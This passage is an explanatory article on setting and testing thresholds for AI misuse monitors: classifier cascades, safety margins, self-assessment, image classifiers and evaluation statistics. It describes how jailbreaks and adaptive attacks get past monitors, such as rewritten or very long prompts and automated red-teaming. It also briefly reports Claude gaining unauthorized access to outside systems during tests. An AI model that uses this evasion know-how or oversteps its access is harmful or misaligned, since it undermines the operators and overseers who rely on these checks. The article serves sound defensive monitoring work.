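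Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic in December 2025 without letting it refuse anything. The first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. With a first stage that uses almost no compute, the formula gives a total of about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic. That is about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 43%, in line with the eightfold reduction they report.

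The table compares four systems from the paper. A "serious failure" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Production traffic refused | Computing cost, with the older design at 100 | Serious failures per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate monitors for request and answer | 0.073% | 100 | 1.9 |
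| One monitor reading both together | 0.038% | 150 | 0.9 |
| First cascade | 0.036% | 28 | 0.9 |
| Cascade with activation classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% makes the cascade look better at avoiding false positives than it is, because Anthropic's newer implementation of the older design was already refusing only 0.073% by the time of this comparison. The final system refused slightly more than the two before it, and the clearest gain from that last step is lower cost.

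The evidence that the final system is also harder to get past is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious failure. If it failed as often as the older design, there would be a 12% chance of seeing no more than one serious failure in this testing, and if it failed as often as the first cascade, the chance would be nearly 50%. Nobody found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. Paid testers hadn't found one for the first cascade either, but experts outside the paid programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

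OpenAI's biology monitor also has two tiers. Cunningham and colleagues say the first tier decides only whether a conversation is about biology, and a more expensive monitor reads those that are. How much the second monitor reads therefore depends on how many people ask about biology, not on how suspicious they seem. That could be expensive on a service used by many students, but an attacker may find it harder to hide a question's subject than its purpose.

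### Fable 5 and its safety margin

A more capable model makes each missed case of misuse more harmful, so the threshold should be lower even if the monitor hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, given the right tools, can find new flaws in well-defended software and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI concluded that this model needs stronger safeguards than earlier models did.

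When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to block far more harmless requests than at any earlier launch. In cybersecurity, it blocked requests it knew were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. In biology, it blocked almost all requests. Anthropic explained in August that the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

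Sending flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, made this wide margin easier to accept. The user still gets an answer, so a false flag does less harm than it would if the request were refused. Suppose that on the chat service this cuts the harm from a false flag to a fifth, and that the weaker model gives attackers nothing useful. If the threshold stays at 2.27, the daily loss falls from 34,900 to about 25,600. Lowering the threshold to 1.73, which is now the best setting, catches 90 harmful conversations instead of 77 and reduces the loss to about 18,600. False flags rise from 11,700 to about 42,000 a day, which would be hard to defend if each one led to a refusal.

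Anthropic also argues that a margin limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. It places requests on a line from harmless to dangerous, with the margin in between. An attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier then reaches requests that are probably harmless. This works if the classifier's score rises with the danger of what the user wants. It works less well if an attacker can make a very dangerous request score like a harmless one, which Anthropic treats as a separate and more serious kind of jailbreak.

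Amazon researchers soon reported a way to bypass the cybersecurity safeguards, which led to the export controls that took Fable 5 offline on June 12. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

By Anthropic's account, the new classifier added little direct safety. The company tested many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. The classifier therefore sent these requests to a model that could apparently do much of the same work. Its main benefit may have been helping to get Fable 5 back online, since the government lifted the controls on June 30. A cost rule could include that benefit only if it counted the harm from losing permission to operate as well as the harm from attacks.

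In August Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to spell out more harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests of the retrained classifier, biology requests went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, about 85% less often. Fable 5 could now help people with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

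### Moving the line or improving the monitor?

A company can reduce false flags in three ways. It can raise the threshold, which also lets more attacks through. It can build a more accurate classifier, which raises the ROC curve. Or it can change its rules about what counts as harmful, so that blocking some requests it used to block correctly would now be a false positive. The Fable 5 changes involved all three.

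| Change | What Anthropic altered | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, June | The width of the safety margin | Blocked many more | Meant to miss fewer |
| Cybersecurity update, late June | The classifier | Blocked more during routine coding | Blocked the reported technique over 99% of the time |
| Biology update, August | The written rules and the classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Still "generally" triggered the classifier |

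The June update blocked more requests, both harmful and harmless, as a lower threshold would. Anthropic trained a new classifier, but that doesn't show that the ROC curve rose. To find out, the company would have to compare the old and new classifiers at thresholds that flag the same share of harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues compared several classifiers this way, first tuning each to flag 0.1% of WildChat and then testing them on recorded attacks.

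The August update looks more like a real improvement, although the new rules explain some of it. If the chat service started with a threshold of 1.83 and did nothing but raise it until false flags fell by 85%, detection would drop from 88% to 67%. To get the same reduction while keeping detection at 88%, it would need a monitor that separates harmful from harmless conversations by about 3.7 standard deviations instead of 3. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad ends), but it doesn't give detection rates from before or after the update.

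Neither of Anthropic's posts gives the share of all requests that went to a weaker model at launch. An 85% reduction could be a fall from 10% of biology questions to 1.5%, or from 90% to 13.5%. The second is probably closer, since the launch classifier blocked almost all biology questions.

Companies can also set different thresholds for different users. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals access to some models with safeguards that allow more biology work. A higher threshold would similarly help the chat service's security researchers, whose harmless conversations have a mean score of 1. The usual threshold of 2.27 flags about 10% of these conversations. If harm is as rare among verified researchers as among everyone else, the cost rule raises their threshold to 3.15, because a high score is weaker evidence against someone who normally scores high.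 The monitor then flags only 1.6% of their harmless conversations, but it detects 44% of their harmful ones, down from 77%. Attackers would have a strong reason to pose as researchers, so the service would need to verify identities well.

### Monitors that read conversations afterwards

Offline monitors analyze a conversation after the model has answered. They can't stop that answer, but their thresholds can be lower because a flag doesn't have to interrupt anyone. Anthropic listed offline monitoring alongside real-time classifiers in a May 2025 safeguards report.

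In October 2026 Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, described a method that Anthropic had used since June. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude reports:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, and what kind of harm
- a priority score for human review
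- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence explanation

This costs little because Claude has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more words.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. That rate is about 20 times the share of traffic that the real-time cascade would have refused.

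However, these percentages measure agreement with another classifier, not the share of all misuse caught. An attack that both classifiers overlook doesn't count as a miss. They may well overlook the same attacks, especially if an attacker has gotten Claude to treat a harmful project as legitimate. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified.

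With those rates, fewer than 1% of flags on the chat service would be correct. For milder misuse that occurs in 1 conversation in 100, about 44% would be correct. The priority score is therefore essential for rare harms, because a small team can use it to decide which conversations to read first. However, language models tend to give the same few scores repeatedly, so many conversations may tie for the last places in the queue.

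Anthropic has also used a cascade to search for misbehaviour by its own models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real outside systems because an evaluation partner had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. A first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because the method for choosing transcripts had overlooked some in which Claude also had access.

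The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This first stage passed 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The fourth incident shows the main weakness of a cascade in practice, which is that even a careful second stage can't find incidents in transcripts the first stage doesn't pass on.

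Many flags can also come from the company's own testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a later scan marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Reviewers set aside known testing, which left 62, and found no clearly concerning misuse. An operator that counted all 1,197 as attacks would greatly overestimate its base rate of attacks and might lower its threshold unnecessarily.

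### OpenAI's image classifier

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse, along with a model card that describes how the classifier works and how well it performs (OpenAI, 2026). The classifier can assess images that nobody has reported before. Older tools compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, so they can't recognise new ones.

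In OpenAI's evaluation on user-uploaded images, the new classifier would have flagged 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Images flagged by the new classifier were therefore about twice as likely to show abuse. A drop in flags alone would be weaker evidence of a better monitor, because OpenAI could also have halved the flags by raising the old tool's threshold, which would normally miss more abuse.

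Early users reported results that aren't directly comparable. Reviewers at fal, which runs AI models that generate images, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a video company, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The first figure covers only high-confidence flags, and a confirmed problem needn't lead to a ban. Precision also depends on how common abuse is on each service. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the model card explains why precision can differ between a test set and real traffic. Each company therefore has to measure precision on its own traffic before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

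A single threshold can also protect some children less than others. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) cite model card figures showing that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. They credit OpenAI with revealing the gap and note that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their developers publish no model cards.

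Lowering the threshold for the affected group could close the gap, but it would have serious drawbacks. If scores followed bell curves like those on the chat service, the threshold would have to fall by 0.7 to 1 standard deviation. A fall of 0.7 would raise a false positive rate of 0.1% to about 0.8%, so innocent images of Black children would be about eight times as likely to be flagged. The software would also have to guess the race of the child in every image. Better training data seems a much better remedy, if developers can get it lawfully.

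### Acting on a flag without good review

OpenAI gives the classifier free only to approved organisations. ROOST, whose review software works with it, says these organisations must have a way to review flagged images and report abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* also recommends human review of high-confidence or high-severity signals for higher-risk products. The chat service in the earlier example sent doubtful conversations to reviewers and automatically blocked those that were almost certainly misuse. Here, near-certain cases need a reviewer too, because a mistake means accusing an innocent person of a serious crime.

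Such a mistake can cause extreme stress, as three Instagram users described in a July 2025 BBC report. Meta had wrongly accused them of breaking Instagram's rules on child sexual exploitation and told them it had permanently disabled their accounts. It restored the accounts soon after the BBC raised the cases with Meta's press office. More than 100 people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them.

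These reports don't show how often Meta makes this mistake, because people contact journalists when they have a grievance. Meta has more than 3 billion users, so wrongly banning even one in a million would affect over 3,000 people. The quick reversals are more damning, because they suggest that the evidence needed to clear these people was available but the ordinary appeals process hadn't corrected the mistakes.

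Raising the threshold is a poor substitute for review. Suppose the chat service decided that wrongly accusing and banning someone was as bad as missing a harmful conversation. Without reviewers, it should ban only people whose conversations were at least 50% likely to be harmful, which means a threshold of about 4.57. It would catch 6 of the 100 harmful conversations a day and still ban about two innocent people. With careful reviewers and a threshold of 2.27, it could catch 77 and clear innocent people before they lost their accounts.

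Operators can also limit the harm of a false alarm by choosing responses they can reverse. When ChatGPT detects an attempt to find child abuse material, it now shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. An innocent person would still find the warning upsetting, but would lose a day's access instead of years of messages and photos.

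## How can a threshold be tested before it is relied on?

The area under the ROC curve, which developers often quote for a monitor, is a poor guide to the monitor's performance at a particular threshold. The area averages the detection rate over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, so rates below 0.1%, where a large service may have to operate, contribute at most 0.001 to it. A monitor that caught nothing at false positive rates up to 0.1% and everything at higher rates would have an area of 0.999, better than the 0.98 of the chat service's monitor. Yet at a threshold that raises 1,000 false flags a day, it would catch none of the 100 harmful conversations, while the chat service's monitor catches 46.

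Real monitors can come close to this. *Beyond AUROC* tests four detectors that use a model's internal activity to detect jailbreaks, and a simpler one that flags improbable text, on four open models and twelve families of published attacks. For one detector on Llama 3, the area under the ROC curve was 0.918 for one attack family. If the scores for attacks and harmless inputs followed bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch about 55% of those attacks at the test's false positive rate of 3.2%. It caught 0.2%. On Llama 2, it caught 11% of the same family at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%, because the attacks' scores were bunched just below the threshold that gave the lower rate.

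A partial area leaves out the high false positive rates that no operator would accept. Alfano and colleagues use only the area A under the curve up to a false positive rate of α = 10%, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1:

partial area = ½ × (1 + (A − α²/2) / (α − α²/2)).

Comparing monitors by partial area instead of full area can change which one looks best. On 1,750 cybersecurity requests, the paper's own monitor had the largest full area, but all three language models compared with it had larger partial areas.

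A false positive rate of even 10% is far too high for a large service, so developers should publish the detection rate at a stated low false positive rate, separately for each kind of attack. In *Beyond AUROC*, at a target false positive rate of 1%, no detector that read internal activity had an average detection rate above 41.6% across the twelve attack families, although these detectors' average areas under the ROC curve were as high as 0.962.

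### How many examples a test needs

If a monitor's false positive rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n harmless items is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when f is about 3/n, so a test with no flags shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 harmless items if none are flagged, and more if any are.

| Flags in the test | Upper limit on the false positive rate | Items needed to support a rate below 0.05% |
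|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 6,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 9,500 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | about 15,500 |
| 10 | 17/n | about 34,000 |

Planning for zero flags is optimistic. A monitor with a true flag rate of 0.04% meets the claim but has only a 9% chance of flagging none of 6,000 items.

Alfano and colleagues ran several monitors on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, and one of them, GLM-5.3 Flash, flagged none at its stricter setting. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.09% on its false-flag rate, while they report 0.12% from a slightly more cautious formula. A rate of 0.12% would still mean 1,200 false flags a day on the chat service.

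The arithmetic assumes that the items are independent and correctly labelled. Six thousand messages from 60 people provide much less evidence than 6,000 from different people, because false flags cluster on certain users. Labelling errors matter more as the target rate falls. If 1 in 1,000 supposedly harmless items is really harmful, a monitor that catches them all will seem to have a false positive rate of at least 0.1%. Alfano and colleagues inspected passages within harmful sessions that their monitor had flagged but that had been labelled harmless, and many appeared to be harmful. Someone should read every flagged item in such a test, which is manageable because there are few.

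Estimates of detection become unreliable much sooner because harmful examples are scarce. The same rule applies to misses, so a monitor that catches 30 out of 30 known attacks could still miss 10% of attacks like them. In one family in *Beyond AUROC*, a detector caught 14 of 19 examples, which is compatible with a true detection rate of about 50% to 90%. Another family has 500 examples, but all are versions of a single request, so *Beyond AUROC* checks the result on a further set built from 850 different requests.

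### Thresholds that don't carry over

A threshold that flags 1% of one set of conversations can flag much more of another. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of conversations with chatbots. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the LMSYS prompts flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat ones, so they missed more attacks than thresholds set to flag 1% of the WildChat prompts.

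The mismatch can be worse if the calibration prompts don't come from a chatbot's users at all. *Beyond AUROC* first set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions. On real users' prompts, its main detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. Each threshold was based on only 200 prompts, so chance could have produced a rate of up to about 9%, but most combinations of detector and model exceeded that.

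Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought false positives back to about 5%, but cut the main detector's average detection rate on Llama 2 from 96.5% to 57%. Much of the earlier rate had come from flagging far more prompts than the false-positive limit allowed.

Alfano and colleagues describe a full calibration for a monitor that reads a model's activations during long sessions in which the model uses tools. Harmless requests and harmless answers have different ranges of scores, so each kind gets its own threshold:

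1. Find the threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests and, separately, the one that flags 1% of harmless answers.
2. Subtract the matching threshold from every score. A session's score is the largest result.
3. Find the offset that at most 1% of harmless sessions reach, and add it to both thresholds.
4. Keep both thresholds fixed in all later tests.

Step 1 sets the gap between the two thresholds, and step 3 shifts both by the same amount. Step 3 is necessary because a long session has many chances to trigger a false flag, and one flag can interrupt the whole session.

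With 3,846 harmless sessions, a 1% budget allows 38 flags. The activation monitor flagged 38 sessions, but Kimi K3, a language model, flagged only 23 because so many of its whole-number scores tied. Its results at "1%" are therefore for a rate of 0.6%. An operator could use the rest of the budget by flagging a random selection of the tied sessions.

Finer scores don't always solve the problem. Karne scored requests by the probability that each text monitor assigned to the verdict "unsafe". For gpt-oss-safeguard, the 1% threshold was within a hundred-millionth of 1, and running the monitor again changed its verdict on 17% to 25% of requests.

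Even after this careful calibration, the activation monitor's results depended heavily on where the sessions came from. The table shows its results with the thresholds fixed at the 1% setting.

| Source of the sessions | Harmless sessions flagged | Harmful sessions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding | 0.09% | none in the set |
| Synthetic campaign | 0.21% | 92.1% |
| Real deployment | 1.32% | 72.7% |
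| Gray Swan, a supplier of test attacks | 1.75% | 77.0% |
| Handshake, another supplier | 3.61% | 93.2% |

Testing only on the synthetic sessions would have overstated detection in real deployment by about 19 percentage points and understated false flags by a factor of six.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind deliberately made their test harder by choosing thresholds on one kind of data and testing them on others, such as coding prompts and very long documents. When choosing a threshold, they gave a percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of a percentage point of misses. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, this weighting makes one miss count as much as about 1,000 false flags, the same ratio as on the chat service.

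A single detection rate would hide a monitor's failures on particular kinds of attack. The selected monitor missed 8.6% of short attacks written in the ordinary way but 42% of those that a language model had rewritten. Another design missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks in very long prompts.

### Catches that make no difference

Some detections don't prevent any harm, because the model would have refused the request anyway. Karne took 647 harmful requests and used a language model to write versions that stated the same aim with varying explicitness. Google's Gemma 4 answered 12 of the most explicit versions and 340 of the least explicit. The monitors were also more likely to flag explicit versions, so they tended to miss the requests that the model answered.

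Among the least explicit versions of the requests, the seven monitors caught those the model refused 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as those it answered, at a 1% false positive rate. Qwen3Guard, for example, caught 40% of these versions overall, but 55% of those the model refused and only 26% of those it answered. The 26% figure is the better guide to how much harm the monitor would prevent.

Lowering the threshold didn't remove the gap. Even at a 10% false positive rate, the four monitors that read text caught refused requests 1.7 times as often as answered ones on average. Flagging a request when either of two monitors flagged it was no better than using the best single monitor at the same false positive rate. But after Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at every level of explicitness, it caught 89% of the answered requests in a held-out set, up from 24%.

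Karne argues that catching a request the model would refuse "adds nothing". That is true if the monitor's only job is to stop the answer. But a flag on a refused request can still help an operator decide whether to close an account, so it makes sense to report the catch rate both with and without refused requests.

### Testing against people who adapt

A fixed attack set tests a monitor only against attacks that have already been written. *Beyond AUROC* excludes adaptive attackers by design. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that an automated attacker had developed against the model without their monitor, so the attacker could not adapt to the monitor. In the replay, successful attacks that went unflagged fell from 8.27% of attempts to 0.56%. One such success may be all an attacker needs, and 16 of the 88 harmful goals still had at least one.

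Defences can perform far worse when attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had mostly found success rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low attack success rates on a fixed benchmark let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. That comparison used only 40 cases, selected for being vulnerable, because running every adaptive attack on the full set would have cost too much.

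Cost is also why *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses only fixed attacks, and it presents its standard as a minimum. A monitor that fails a fixed-attack test isn't ready for use, but one that passes may still fail against an attacker who studies it.

Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get past a monitor, comes closer to the real threat. "Nobody succeeded" means little unless the operator also reports how many people tried, how long they spent, what tools they had and how much they knew. The 3/n rule doesn't apply because testers learn from their failures, so a thousand failed attempts don't put an upper limit on the chance that the next one works.

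The effort needed to find a first successful attack is often a more useful measure than the share of attempts that succeed. Cunningham and colleagues report both measures for Anthropic's classifiers. Against the older design, testers took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four attacks that worked on all eight test questions. Against the monitor that reads request and answer together, they found only one such attack, which took 100 hours. The first cascade had the same rate of serious failures per attempt as that monitor, but testers found them sooner, after 33 hours on average.

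Making attacks hard to find offers limited protection if attackers can share them, because only the first attacker has to do the work. The effort required can also fall quickly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes an automated red-teaming system that the company compared with people competing for bounties between April and September 2026. The system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of the company's biological weapons classifiers. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. A monitor that withstood 1,000 hours of human effort in 2025 may offer much less protection now, so operators should repeat these tests whenever better tools appear.

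### Trying the threshold on live traffic

In a silent trial, such as the one Anthropic ran in December 2025, the monitor records what it would have flagged but takes no action. This measures false flags on the same kind of traffic the monitor will handle in use. On the chat service, one day at a threshold of 3.09 would produce about 1,050 flags, enough to estimate the flag rate to within about 6%. The total number of flags is also an upper limit on the number of false flags, and finding it requires no labeling.

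A silent trial reveals much less about attackers, because they have no reason to adapt to a new threshold that doesn't yet affect them. The operator also can't count missed attacks unless reviewers read some unflagged conversations. The operator should keep the old threshold in force during the trial to keep stopping the attacks it already catches.

Staged release limits the damage while attackers begin to respond. The operator might first enforce the new threshold for 1% of users, or offer a more dangerous model only to verified customers. But 1% of the chat service's users would together have about one harmful conversation a day, so a fall in detection could go unnoticed for months. The first users may also not include determined attackers.

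It is usually safer to start with a low threshold and raise it later, as Anthropic in effect did with Fable 5's biology classifier. If the first threshold is too low, users complain and the operator can see the false flags, but if it is too high, the operator may not learn what the monitor missed until someone has been hurt.

Every test needs repeating after the monitor itself changes, because a change that improves detection of one attack can weaken detection of others. The main detector in *Beyond AUROC* compares each prompt with a bank of reference examples. Replacing 200 of these with examples resembling one attack family raised detection of that family on Llama 3 from 0.2% to 100%. On Mistral, the same change worsened detection of that family and cut average detection of the other eleven families from 47% to under 10%.

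### A short procedure

1. Decide what each flag will lead to, and work out a first threshold from the harm done by a false flag and by a miss. Set the highest false positive rate that users and reviewers can bear.
2. Calibrate the threshold on recent harmless conversations from the service itself. Then measure the false positive rate on conversations from other users in a later week. Supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations with no flags, or 17,000 with ten.
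3. Measure detection at that threshold for each kind of attack, both overall and for requests the model would answer. State how many examples each figure rests on and how many are synthetic.
4. Have skilled people and the best available automated tools try to get past the monitor. Tell them anything that a real attacker could find out, including the threshold, and record what the first success cost.
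5. Run the threshold silently for at least a week alongside the old one. Have reviewers read a sample of the flagged conversations and a sample from just below the threshold.
6. Enforce it in stages, starting with a lower threshold than the tests suggest. Raise it only if reviewers find little harm among the conversations that the higher threshold would let through.
7. Write down in advance what will trigger a new round of tests, such as a more capable model, a change in the traffic, a successful attack, or harmful conversations gathering just below the threshold. Keep some attacks out of all earlier rounds, so that nobody can tune the monitor to them.
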